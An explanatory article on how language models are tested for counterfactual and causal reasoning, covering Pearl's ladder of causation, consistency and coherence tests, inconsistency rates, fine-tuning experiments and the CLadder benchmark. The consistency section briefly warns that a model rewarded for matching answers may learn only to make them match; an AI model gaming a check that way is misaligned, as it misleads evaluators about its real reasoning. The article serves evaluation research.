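# Testing counterfactual reasoning in language models: consistency, coherence and intervention tests

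## What a counterfactual question asks, and what accuracy leaves out

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different, such as whether a patient would have recovered without the drug she took. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the theory behind these tests, gives the example of a civil court deciding whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's action. Large language models answer such questions fluently, and researchers use counterfactual tests to find out whether the answers follow from the facts of the case or only resemble text in the training data. Intervention tests are closely related. In some, the model has to work out what follows if somebody changes something, and in others, the tester changes something in the model's input and observes the model's answer.

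Both kinds of test take their definitions from causal inference, mostly from the work of computer scientist Judea Pearl. The central object in that theory is the structural causal model, a set of variables, each computed by a fixed rule from its causes and background conditions. Given such a model, a counterfactual question about it has an exact answer, so a tester can mark a reply right or wrong.

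### A lamp with two switches

Suppose a staircase lamp has one switch at the bottom of the stairs and another at the top, and is lit exactly when the two switches differ. Let X be the lower switch (1 for up, 0 for down), B the upper switch (coded the same way) and Y the lamp (1 for lit, 0 for dark). Then Y = X xor B, where xor ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. The upper switch is up half the time, independently of the lower one, and a person at the bottom of the stairs cannot see it.

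*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines a structural causal model as four items, ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. U contains the background variables, whose values come from outside the model. V contains the variables whose values the model determines, F contains one rule for each variable in V, and P(U) gives the probabilities of the background values. In the lamp example, U contains B and whatever led somebody to leave the lower switch where it is, and V contains X and Y. The background values determine everything else, so each assignment U = u describes a single case, such as one evening on the stairs or one patient.

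Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, the "ladder of causation". Questions at the level of association are about what we can learn from an observation. We learn nothing about the lamp from seeing the lower switch up, because the hidden switch is as likely to be up as down, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.5.

At the level of intervention, somebody sets a variable by force. The notation do(X = 1) means that the constant 1 replaces the rule for X and every other rule stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. A cook could set the flame to low by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it, whatever the position of the gas knob. The meat would come out rare, but the knob would not move, because forcing a variable to a value can change its effects but not its causes. If somebody forces the lower switch up, the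 lamp is lit with probability 0.5, written P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5.

Seeing and doing give the same number here only because nothing links the two switches. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of an invented drug for which the numbers differ sharply. Physicians give the drug mostly to patients with a certain symptom, which appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if the official gave it to no one. The drug looks good in the records because it went to people who were likely to survive anyway.

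The third level is the counterfactual. Suppose that one evening the lower switch was down and the lamp was lit. Would the lamp have been lit if the lower switch had been up? The answer is certainly no. The lamp is lit only when the switches differ, so the upper switch must have been up, and with both switches up the lamp would have been dark.

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, divides this computation into three steps:

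1. Abduction: use what was observed to update beliefs about the background. Here the probability that B = 1 rises from 0.5 to 1.
2. Action: replace the rule for X with the constant in the question, here X = 1, and leave the wiring and the inferred value of B alone.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome in the altered model, here Y = 1 xor 1 = 0.

Pearl writes Y_x(u) for the value Y would have had in case u if X had been x. For this evening, Y_1(u) = 0. Abduction sometimes leaves more than one possible background, and then the answer is a probability. In the drug example, about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug.

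The answer also depends on the question's grammar. Pearl illustrates this with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". The first sentence treats Kennedy's death as a known fact and changes only the explanation, while the second supposes a different course of events in which he might have lived. Similarly, a reader given "If the lower switch was in fact up that evening" would assume the lamp was still lit and conclude that the upper switch was down. Given "Had the lower switch been up", the reader would leave the upper switch where it was and conclude that the lamp would have been dark. A model that confuses the two readings may reason correctly but answer a different question from the one it was given.

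### Why the third level needs its own questions

A second staircase could have a lower switch that does nothing and a lamp that follows the upper switch, so that Y = B. Nobody could tell the two staircases apart by watching the lower switch and the lamp, or by experimenting on the lower switch.

| Question about the lower switch | Working switch (Y = X xor B) | Dummy switch (Y = B) |
|---|---|---|
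| It is up. How likely is the lamp to be lit? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Somebody forces it up. How likely is the lamp to be lit? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It was down and the lamp was lit. How likely is it that the lamp would have been lit had the switch been up? | 0 | 1 |

Bareinboim and colleagues use almost the same pair of models, with a treatment in place of the switch and survival in place of the lamp. A randomised trial would find no effect of the treatment in either model. Yet in one model, a patient who took the treatment and died would have died without it too, while in the other the patient would have lived. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem generalises this by showing that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at a higher level unanswered. The practical reason, according to *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, is that nobody can rerun an experiment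 without the drug on people who have already had it.

The theorem is about what can be determined from data, so it does not imply that a language model will find counterfactual questions harder. It does mean that a counterfactual question usually has no determinate answer if the test item gives only experimental results. The test writer also has to include the rule, or enough of it to rule out the dummy switch.

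A test question can also fail to be counterfactual because it gives the solver too much information. Asking about the past is not enough to make a question counterfactual in Pearl's sense, although *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes counterfactual questions as typically looking back at events that have already occurred and interventional ones as looking forward. If the question reveals that the upper switch was up, the solver can put X = 1 and B = 1 into the rule and get the answer without inferring anything from the lamp. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Executable Counterfactuals* that many published tests have this flaw, because without a hidden variable there is no abduction and the question is only about an intervention. They add that many of the studies they list were testing robustness or bias and never meant "counterfactual"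 in the causal sense. Anyone reading a claim about counterfactual reasoning should therefore check whether the test questions left a variable for the solver to infer.

Test builders also differ in how they count the levels. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) adds a "rung 0" for causal discovery, the task of working out which variables cause which.

### What an accuracy score reports

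A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, usually scored by accuracy, the share of individual questions that a model answers correctly. Chen and colleagues found that earlier causal evaluations typically relied on a single metric, such as accuracy. Accuracy is easy to compute and to compare across models, but it can mislead in two ways when the questions are causal.

A model can answer a counterfactual question correctly from memory. Two-switch staircase lamps are common, and a model that has read about them can answer, without applying any rule, that flipping either switch changes whether the lamp is lit. But suppose the question says an electrician has rewired the lamp to light only when both switches are up. If the lower switch is up and the upper one is down, the lamp is dark, and flipping the lower switch leaves it dark, so remembering how ordinary staircase lamps work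 would lead to the wrong answer. Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, treat this as a contrast between recall and reasoning, and hold that accuracy on familiar questions cannot separate them. Changing the premise helps but does not guarantee that a test measures reasoning, because the new questions may contain shortcuts, which are surface features that predict the right answer without the reasoning.

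Accuracy also doesn't measure how a model's answers relate to each other. Suppose a tester describes 100 evenings on which the lower switch was up, the upper switch was down and the lamp was lit. The description gives both switch positions, so no abduction is needed. For each evening, the tester asks whether the lamp was lit (a factual question) and whether it would have been lit had the lower switch been down (a counterfactual question). The correct answers are yes to the first and no to the second. Model A gets both questions right on 50 evenings and both wrong on the other 50. Model B gets only the factual question right on 50 evenings and only the counterfactual question right on the other 50. Both models score 50% on each kind of question.

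Model A answers yes and no, or no and yes, so its answers imply on every evening that the lower switch makes a difference, even when they get the direction backwards. Model B answers yes and yes, or no and no, as if the lower switch were the dummy. Hüyük and colleagues make the same point about necessity. A cause was necessary for an effect if both occurred and the effect would not have occurred without the cause, so a model has to get both answers right to recognise necessity in a given case. Model A does this on 50 evenings and Model B on none. The gap is narrower at higher scores, but a model that scores 90% on each kind of question may still get both answers right in anywhere from 80% to 90% of cases. Hüyük and colleagues therefore propose inconsistency rates, which measure how often a model's paired answers are wrong about whether a cause was necessary or sufficient.

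### Four things the tests measure

Correctness under a changed premise is the closest to ordinary accuracy. The tester alters a rule or a fact, works out the new answer and checks the model's reply against it. The answer key is reliable only if the premise is clear. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, give the example of supposing that 6 is a prime number and then asking whether it is divisible by 2. The premise implies "no". But nobody can change a fact of arithmetic the way they can force a switch, and a reader who keeps 2 × 3 = 6 has grounds to answer "yes". The rewired lamp avoids this problem because its new rule is explicit.

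Consistency is agreement between logically related answers, whether or not they are true. Lin and colleagues pose a question, change it, then undo the change, and compare the model's last answer with its first. A model that wrongly answers "dark" both times is consistent. This makes the test useful where no answer key exists, and it separates how well a model handles the change from whether it knew the original answer. However, a model that answers "dark" to everything also passes every time, and Lin and colleagues warn that a model rewarded in training for matching answers may learn only to make them match.

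Sensitivity is whether a model's answer changes when a change in the question should change it. A model that always answers "dark" is not sensitive. Flipping one switch should change the answer about the lamp, but repainting the staircase should not. A tester needs both kinds of item, because otherwise a model that changes its answer whenever the question changes will look sensitive. In the datasets that Lin and colleagues use, some alterations add irrelevant information to a problem, and others insert a condition that changes the reasoning.

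Coherence is the most demanding of the four, because it concerns all the answers at once and whether a single causal model could have produced them. Suppose a language model that does not know the wiring gives three answers about a lamp whose lower switch people set without regard to the rest of the circuit:

- If somebody forces the lower switch up, the lamp will be lit half the time.
- On an evening when the switch was down and the lamp was lit, it would have been dark had the switch been up.
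- On an evening when the switch was down and the lamp was dark, it would also have been dark had the switch been up.

Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot, because the last two imply that the lamp is always dark when the lower switch is up. A test that compared answers only in pairs would miss the conflict. The theory states the general requirement as axioms of structural counterfactuals, and *CausalProfiler* (2025), a generator of synthetic benchmarks, checks its own causal models against them. One axiom, effectiveness, is that a variable forced to a value has that value. Like consistency, coherence does not guarantee truth, since a model could mistake the working switch for a dummy, answer every question on that assumption, and be coherent but wrong about the lamp.

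### Two meanings of "intervention test"

An intervention can be a change to the world that a question describes. For example, somebody on the staircase forces the switch up, and the language model has to work out what the lamp does. This tests causal reasoning, and the correct answer comes from the structural causal model of the lamp.

In the other sense, the tester intervenes on the language model itself. The model's input or written reasoning corresponds to the switch, and its answer corresponds to the lamp. A tester might insert the false line "the upper switch is down" into the model's reasoning and let it continue. If the final answer stays the same, that line did not determine it. The test concerns faithfulness, meaning whether the reasoning a model writes determines its answer. A model could do badly on it while answering every question about the lamp correctly.

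In some procedures, the tester changes the described world by changing the input. Lin and colleagues write a question as a pair (T, Z), where T marks whether the premise is factual or counterfactual and Z is the rest of the content. They treat the switch from T = 0 to T = 1 as an intervention in Pearl's sense.

A tester who controls a language model's software and random seed can run the model twice, changing only one sentence in the prompt, and see directly what it would have answered had that sentence been different. This is an advantage over interventions on patients, because a doctor who has treated a patient cannot go back and observe the same patient without the treatment. If the tester cannot fix the seed, the answer may change by chance alone, so the tester needs repeated runs with and without the edit to separate its effect from the noise.

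## Scoring the factual and the counterfactual answer together

The simplest improvement on a single accuracy figure is to split it in two. The factual error rate (F-ER) is the share of cases in which a model gets the factual question wrong, and the counterfactual error rate (CF-ER) is the share in which it gets the counterfactual question wrong:

F-ER = P(Ŷ ≠ Y)

CF-ER = P(Ŷ_X′ ≠ Y_X′)

Here Y is what happened, Y_X′ is what would have happened if the cause X had taken its other value, and a hat marks the model's answer.

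González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, found that a model's error rates on factual and counterfactual questions can differ widely. They asked GPT-2, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 whether 6 divides each number from 1 to 50, and repeated every question ten times. They also asked a counterfactual version, such as whether 6 would divide 10 if 10 had 3 as a prime factor and kept all its other prime factors. Mentioning the other prime factors keeps the changed premise clear. GPT-3.5-turbo was almost perfect on the direct questions but got more than 25% of the counterfactual ones wrong, while GPT-4 had a low error rate on both.

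As the staircase lamp example with Models A and B showed, the two error rates alone don't show whether a model's factual and counterfactual mistakes occur in the same cases. From 2024, a group of researchers centred on Microsoft Research Cambridge therefore developed scores that combine the two answers about each case.

### The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

The group started from two quantities that Pearl had defined in 1999. The probability of necessity (PN) looks at cases where the cause and the effect both occurred, and is the share of them in which the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The probability of sufficiency (PS) looks at cases where neither occurred, and is the share in which the cause would have produced the effect. With x and y for "present" and x′ and y′ for "absent":

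PN = P(Y_x′ = y′ | X = x, Y = y)

PS = P(Y_x = y | X = x′, Y = y′)

Suppose an alarm sounds if there is smoke or somebody presses a button, and the four combinations of smoke and button are equally likely. The cause of interest is the smoke.

| Case | Smoke | Button pressed | Alarm | Alarm if the smoke had been otherwise | Was smoke necessary, or would it have been sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
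| 1 | yes | yes | sounds | sounds | not necessary |
| 2 | yes | no | sounds | silent | necessary |
| 3 | no | yes | sounds | sounds | neither question applies |
| 4 | no | no | silent | sounds | sufficient |

Smoke and alarm occur together in cases 1 and 2, and the smoke was necessary in one of them, so PN = 1/2. Both are absent only in case 4, where smoke would have set off the alarm, so PS = 1.

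### Comparing a model's implied probabilities with the true ones

González and Nori use a language model as a source of data. They ask it the factual and the counterfactual question for every case, compute the PN and PS that its answers imply, and compare these with the values that follow from the actual rule. For the computation they use two formulas:

PN = [P(y) − P(y | do(x′))] / P(x, y)

PS = [P(y | do(x)) − P(y)] / P(x′, y′)

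The formulas hold only if the effect is monotonic in the cause, meaning the cause never prevents the effect. Without that condition, observations and experiments generally give only bounds on PN.

In their main example, the cause is divisibility by 3, the effect is divisibility by 6, and the cases are the numbers from 1 to 400. Of the 133 multiples of 3, 66 are even, so P(y) = P(x, y) = 66/400 = 0.165. A number that isn't divisible by 3 can't be divisible by 6, so P(y | do(x′)) = 0 and PN = 0.165/0.165 = 1. If every number were divisible by 3, half would be divisible by 6, so P(y | do(x)) = 0.5. The other 267 numbers are divisible by neither 3 nor 6, so PS = (0.5 − 0.165)/(267/400), or about 0.50. González and Nori report that GPT-4's answers implied a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505.

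The results were much worse on González and Nori's other problems. One problem was whether the sum of three integers is even, and another was whether three children would be happy with a given split of 20 candies. To allow for variation in the replies, González and Nori resampled each model's answers 500 times and recomputed PN and PS each time. Their γ-overlap score is the share of these estimates that fall within γ of the true value. Across these problems and the three models, only GPT-4's estimates for divisibility by 6 overlapped with the true values. These results are for models from 2019 to 2023, which were told to answer as concisely as possible.

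The implied PN is also sensitive to small errors. When González and Nori flipped 5% of the correct counterfactual answers at random in the divisibility problem, the estimated PN fell from 1 to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. The drop follows from the formula. Suppose a model is told to imagine that a number is not divisible by 3, and in 5% of cases it wrongly answers that the number is divisible by 6. The numerator falls from 0.165 to 0.115, and PN falls to 0.70. With 20% errors, the numerator is negative and so is PN, which a probability cannot be. González and Nori obtained negative values for some models.

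Anyone reusing the method should check monotonicity first, because the problem about even sums does not satisfy it. Changing one of the integers from odd to even can make the sum even or odd, depending on the other two. PN is 1 by definition, since changing the parity of one number always changes the parity of the sum, but the formula gives (0.5 − 0.5)/0.25 = 0. A model that answers at random also gets about 0 from the formula, which may be why GPT-2, the weakest of the three models, had an accurate PN on this problem.

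### Why Hüyük and colleagues count case by case

PN and PS are averages, so mistakes in different cases can cancel out. Suppose a model answers every factual question about the alarm correctly but swaps the two counterfactual answers for the cases with smoke. It answers that without the smoke the alarm would have been silent in case 1, where somebody pressed the button, and would have sounded in case 2, where nobody did.

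| Case | Correct answer: alarm if the smoke had been otherwise | Model's answer | Correct verdict on necessity | Model's verdict | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sounds | silent | not necessary | necessary | no |
| 2 | silent | sounds | necessary | not necessary | no |
| 3 | sounds | sounds | does not apply | does not apply | yes |
| 4 | sounds | sounds | does not apply | does not apply | yes |

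The model's output labels smoke as necessary in one of the two cases with smoke, so its implied PN is 1/2, which is the true value. Its PS is also correct, even though its answers about necessity are wrong in both of those cases.

Hüyük and colleagues therefore label each case "necessary", "not necessary" or, if the cause or the effect was absent, "does not apply". The necessity inconsistency rate (N-IR) is the share of all cases in which the label implied by the model's answers differs from the true one. For the alarm this is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. The sufficiency inconsistency rate (S-IR) works the same way, except that sufficiency is judged in cases where the cause and the effect are both absent. For the alarm it is 0. If the N-IR is 0, the implied PN must be correct, but the N-IR can be high even when the PN is correct, as it is for the alarm.

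To compare the scores, Hüyük and colleagues simulated three models with the same average error rate. The first made mistakes only on counterfactual questions. The second made mistakes on factual and counterfactual questions independently. The third got either both answers right or both wrong in each case. The first model looked best on PN and PS, but only because its errors happened to cancel. The third did best on N-IR and S-IR, and beat models with much lower average error rates, because its mistakes were concentrated in fewer cases.

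The name "inconsistency rate" is a little misleading, because the score compares a model's verdicts with the truth as well as with each other. A model that answered every question as if the alarm needed both smoke and a pressed button would be coherent but wrong, and its N-IR and S-IR would both be 0.5. The names "factual inconsistency rate" and "counterfactual inconsistency rate" in González and Nori's earlier work can also confuse readers, because both are ordinary error rates.

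### Cases that neither score covers

In case 3 there is no smoke, but the alarm sounds because somebody pressed the button. If a model said that smoke would have silenced the alarm, the mistake would change neither N-IR nor S-IR. The same is true of mistaken counterfactual answers in cases where the cause is present and the effect is absent. This combination cannot occur with this alarm, but it can with other systems.

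Hüyük and colleagues add two more inconsistency rates to cover these cases. AN-IR is the rate for absent necessity, which is whether the effect occurred only because the cause was missing, as in the question about case 3. AS-IR is the rate for absent sufficiency, which is whether removing the cause would have produced the effect. The average inconsistency rate (Avg-IR) is the mean of all four rates.

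This average gives more weight to factual questions than its name suggests. A wrong factual answer puts a case in the wrong category, so two of the four labels are wrong no matter what the model says about the counterfactual. If the factual answer is right and the counterfactual answer is wrong, only one label is wrong. It follows that:

Avg-IR = ½ × F-ER + ¼ × P(factual answer right and counterfactual answer wrong)

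The worst possible Avg-IR is 0.5, and a model that gets every factual question right and every counterfactual question wrong scores only 0.25. Readers who mistake Avg-IR for an error rate will think a weak model is better than it is.

The rates also depend on how often each situation comes up in the test. If only 1% of cases had smoke, the model that swaps its answers would have an N-IR of 0.01, although it would still be wrong about every case with smoke. A tester should therefore report how many cases had the cause and effect present, along with F-ER, CF-ER and the combined scores.

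The scores work only when the causal model is known and the cause and effect are each either present or absent. González and Nori used GPT-4 to convert free-text answers to yes or no, and any errors in that step would count against the model being tested. The divisibility and candy questions state all the relevant numbers and leave nothing for abduction, so by the stricter definition they test only intervention.

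### Published inconsistency rates

Hüyük and colleagues worked with Phi-3 mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. They used simplified versions of three real problems: choosing a breast cancer treatment, identifying a fault on a power transmission line, and solving a grade-school mathematics question. Before any additional training, the model had these rates:

| Problem | F-ER | CF-ER | N-IR | S-IR | AN-IR | AS-IR | Avg-IR |
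|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer treatment | 23.6% | 28.9% | 20.6% | 4.3% | 11.5% | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| Transmission line | 16.4% | 27.1% | 13.7% | 27.5% | 2.7% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Mathematics (one version) | 47.4% | 26.3% | 0% | 61.5% | 48.2% | 0% | 27.4% |

In the cancer problem, the highest of the four inconsistency rates is AS-IR, which the original pair of scores leaves out. In the mathematics problem, every model gets an N-IR of 0% because the cause is never present unless somebody intervenes, so necessity is never tested. Unusually, the model also made more mistakes on the factual questions than on the counterfactual ones in this problem.

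*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) applied N-IR and S-IR to more models. Its system automatically alters existing benchmark questions, and for this test it produced yes-or-no versions of questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, had the best combination of N-IR and S-IR. The Llama models with about 8 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had the worst. GPT-4o and the Llama models with 70 billion parameters did better than the two smallest Phi-3 models, unlike in the ranking by ordinary accuracy. Most of the models scored around 95% on the original numerical questions, so the paired scores separated models that ordinary GSM8K accuracy barely distinguished. But the rates take a lot of computation, and Xu and colleagues used only 50 questions, so small gaps between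 models mean little.

A related score combines PN and PS into one number. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that the effect would occur with the cause and would not occur without it:

PNS = P(x, y) × PN + P(x′, y′) × PS

For the alarm this is ½ × ½ + ¼ × 1 = ½, which is the probability that nobody presses the button. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) uses PNS to test whether models can follow an effect through several steps. If smoke trips a sensor and the sensor sets off an alarm, the value for the whole path must be consistent with the values for its parts. The paper has separate scores for whether a model's estimates match the true values and whether they match each other, so a model's estimates can be wrong but consistent. Seven models from the Llama, Phi and GPT families were tested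 on a mathematics word problem. For every model except o1, errors grew as the causal paths became more complex.

These figures are for models from 2024 or earlier, and o1's lead suggests they are a poor guide to later reasoning models. In February 2026, Lin and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tested newer open models such as Qwen3 8B. Their consistency test requires a model to undo a change. Most models had higher accuracy than consistency on GSM8K, but consistency was generally higher on CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. High accuracy therefore still did not predict how well a model's related answers agreed.

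In newer work, PN and PS can refer to a different kind of cause. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) treats a step in the model's own written reasoning as the cause, so PN is the probability that the correct answer depends on that step. This PN does not measure whether the model understands how smoke and alarms are related.

### Training on both questions

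Hüyük and colleagues also tried to lower the rates by fine-tuning Phi-3 mini, which means training it further on a small set of examples. They used two standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce correct answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour the better of its own answers to a question.

One training method combines DPO with a new form of feedback for paired questions. The model answers the factual and the counterfactual question in one dialogue, and the training favours the pair of answers that gets more of the four labels right. A pair scores four points if both answers are correct, three if only the factual answer is correct, and two if the factual answer is wrong, whether or not the counterfactual answer is correct.

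The first trial used a puzzle about a party. Anna is happy with at least 4 candies and Bill with at least 6. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill both are, or if he gets at least 10 himself. The model has to decide whether Dave is happy, and then whether he would be if Anna's happiness were reversed. Training on only factual or only counterfactual questions reduced errors on that kind of question but did not improve S-IR. Supervised training on both kinds improved S-IR and the factual error rate but not the counterfactual error rate. DPO with paired feedback substantially improved all three.

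A model tested on the relationship it trained on may only be recalling the examples, so Hüyük and colleagues also tested relationships that were missing from the training data. The table averages the results for each test over whichever of the three real problems allowed it. Each figure is the Avg-IR after training divided by the Avg-IR before it, so 0.50 means training halved the rate and anything above 1 means training made the model worse.

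| Trained on | Tested on | Supervised, factual only | Supervised, both kinds | DPO, both kinds | DPO, paired feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | X → Y | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| X → Y | same cause, new effect | 1.30 | 1.14 | 1.42 | 1.80 |
| X → Y | new cause, same effect | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| A → B and B → C | A → C | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| A → B and A → C | B → C | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
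| A → C and B → C | A → B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Training on both kinds of question usually did better than training on factual questions alone, but the comparison is not quite fair. Every method used the same number of cases in these problems, so the methods that asked two questions per case had twice as many examples. The benefit of pairing the questions is less clear. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that paired feedback gave lower rates in most settings, but it had the lowest rate only in the last two rows. In the other rows, plain supervised training on both kinds of question was as good or better, apart from a negligible difference in the fourth.

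Results were worst when the cause stayed the same and the effect changed. In the cancer problem, paired feedback raised the average error rate from 26% to 77%, much worse than guessing. The model seems to have applied what it learned about one effect to another, where it was wrong.

The good results for a new cause with the same effect also need caution. A model trained on smoke and the alarm, then tested on the button and the alarm, gets the same factual question both times, which is whether the alarm sounds. In the transmission-line problem, supervised training on both kinds of question cut factual errors in this setting from 16.4% to 1.0%, while counterfactual errors hardly changed, from 27.1% to 26.4%. Avg-IR still fell from 14.5% to 7.0%, because it weights the factual answer heavily. Hüyük and colleagues explain the party puzzle results in this setting similarly, attributing the improvement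 in N-IR to better recall and not necessarily to better reasoning.

Later work suggests that the training method affects how far the gains carry over. In 2025, Vashishtha and colleagues trained models on counterfactual questions about code. The gains from supervised fine-tuning did not extend to unfamiliar code structures or to counterfactual mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check, produced gains that extended to both, even with training on code alone. However, *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes fine-tuned models that ignored a counterfactual premise and answered from memorised knowledge. Its detailed evidence consists of individual worked examples, which show that such failures persist after training but not how common they are.

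In medicine, *MedGuideX* (2026) compared ways of combining factual and counterfactual training examples. Mixing both kinds in one round of supervised fine-tuning raised scores by 2.1 points on MedCaseReasoning and 3.1 on MedQA, two medical benchmarks. This was better than using either kind alone. Training on one kind and then the other, in either order, left the model below its starting score on MedCaseReasoning. The largest gains, 8.7 and 6.9 points, came from mixed fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on factual questions. Using counterfactual questions in that last stage instead reduced the gains to 6.0 and 5.6 points. Hüyük and colleagues also found an advantage to mixing, but a model could improve on these benchmarks without getting better at judging whether a cause was necessary.

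## Questions generated from a known causal model

A tester needs an answer key to compute an error rate or an inconsistency rate, but for most real events nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. One way around this is to write the causal model before the question. The tester invents a small world, computes the answer from its rules, and then describes the world in English. A program can repeat this thousands of times with different worlds.

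*CLadder* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of this kind. Its main dataset has 10,112 yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer to exactly half of them is "yes".

### From a causal graph to an English question

The program behind CLadder builds a question in roughly five steps:

1. Choose a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. CLadder has ten, all small.
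2. Choose a story, which gives each variable a name.
3. Choose the probabilities that complete the causal model.
4. Choose a type of question, derive a formula for it from the graph, and compute the answer.
5. Print the background (which variables affect which), the numbers the formula needs, and the question.

One of Jin and colleagues' examples is about education and salaries. Some unobserved factors affect both a person's education and their salary. Living near a college affects education, and education affects salary. The prompt then gives four percentages:

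| | Lives far from a college | Lives close to a college | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a college degree | 40% | 73% | 33 points |
| Has a high salary | 35% | 53% | 18 points |

The question is whether a degree will decrease the chance of a high salary. This is about the average treatment effect, the difference a treatment would make on average if somebody imposed it on everyone:

ATE = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))

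Here X is having a degree and Y is having a high salary. Comparing graduates with non-graduates would not isolate the effect of a degree, because the unobserved factors could make the same people likely to have both a degree and a high salary. But in this world, living near a college can affect salary only through education. So if living near a college leads to 33 extra degrees and 18 extra high salaries per 100 people, the effect per degree is 0.18/0.33, or about 0.55. The effect is positive, so the correct answer is "no".

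The division depends on an assumption missing from the prompt, that a degree helps everyone about equally. Suppose that living near a college never deters anyone from getting a degree. Then 40% of people would get one wherever they lived, 27% would not get one anywhere, and 33% would get one only if they lived close. We can calculate the effect from the percentages only for the last group. If a degree would lower the salaries of the other 67%, the average effect could be negative with the same four percentages. "It depends" would therefore be a reasonable answer. Jin and colleagues publish enough information to reconstruct each causal model in full, so a tester can check the answer against the model itself, which also produced 59 other questions.

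### The ten types of question

In another CLadder story, a husband and wife share an alarm clock. The husband's decision to set it affects whether the wife does, and both decisions affect whether it rings. Two of the question types need a different graph, in which two causes share an effect. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025) gives an example in which talent and hard work both affect admission to elite institutions. The table paraphrases each question type using these two stories and lists the level that Jin and colleagues assign to it in the dataset's documentation.

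| Type | Level | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal distribution | 1 | 1,580 | Is the alarm more likely to ring than not? |
| Correlation | 1 | 1,422 | Is the alarm more likely to ring on mornings when the husband has set it? |
| Explaining away | 1 | 158 | Among admitted students, are the talented ones less likely to be hard-working? |
| Average treatment effect | 2 | 1,422 | Would making the husband set the alarm raise the chance that it rings? |
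| Backdoor adjustment | 2 | 1,580 | To find the husband's effect, should we compare all mornings together, or separately by what the wife did? |
| Collider bias | 2 | 158 | Talent and hard work are correlated among admitted students. Does talent affect hard work? |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 3 | 1,264 | On mornings when the husband set the alarm, would it have been less likely to ring if he had not? |
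| Natural direct effect | 3 | 316 | Does the husband's decision affect the ringing, apart from its influence on his wife? |
| Natural indirect effect | 3 | 790 | Does the husband's decision affect the ringing through its influence on his wife? |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 3 | 1,422 | The alarm rings if either of them sets it, and the wife has not. Would it ring if the husband had not? |

In the collider bias example, talent and hard work have a correlation of −0.66 among admitted students. This is because a student with little talent probably needed hard work to get in, so the correct answer is that talent does not affect hard work.

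The direct and indirect effects are the hardest to tell apart. In one item from the copy of the data that causal-nlp hosts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, the alarm rings with these probabilities:

| Who sets the alarm | Chance that it rings |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 8% |
| Wife only | 54% |
| Husband only | 41% |
| Both | 86% |

The wife sets the alarm on 74% of mornings when her husband has not, but on only 24% when he has. Three different effects follow from these numbers:

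- The average treatment effect compares the husband setting the alarm with his not setting it, and lets the wife react. The alarm rings with probability 0.24 × 0.86 + 0.76 × 0.41 = 0.52 if he sets it and 0.74 × 0.54 + 0.26 × 0.08 = 0.42 if he does not, so the effect is about +0.10.
- For the natural direct effect, the husband sets the alarm but the wife acts as she would have if he had not. The effect is 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) + 0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08), or about +0.32.
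- For the natural indirect effect, the husband does not set the alarm but the wife acts as if he had. The alarm then rings with probability 0.24 × 0.54 + 0.76 × 0.08 = 0.19 instead of 0.42, so the effect is about −0.23.

A solver who computes the average treatment effect when the question is about the indirect effect will get the sign wrong and so answer incorrectly. The last two effects belong to the third level because each combines the husband's behaviour in one situation with the wife's behaviour in another, and nobody can observe both on the same morning.

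A question's level does not always indicate how much work it takes to answer. In the alarm-clock story, nothing affects both the husband's decision to set the alarm and whether it rings, so the probability of ringing is the same whether we see him set it or make him set it. The published solutions for this story use the same formula, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0), for the average treatment effect (level 2) and the effect of treatment on the treated (level 3). A solver that can only compare two observed percentages will therefore get both right.

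Several of the solutions for marginal distributions also print a minus sign where the formula has a plus, as in 0.77 × 0.76 − 0.23 × 0.26 = 0.64, where the result is correct only with a plus. These errors don't affect the answer key, but they matter to anyone who uses the solutions to train a model or grade its working.

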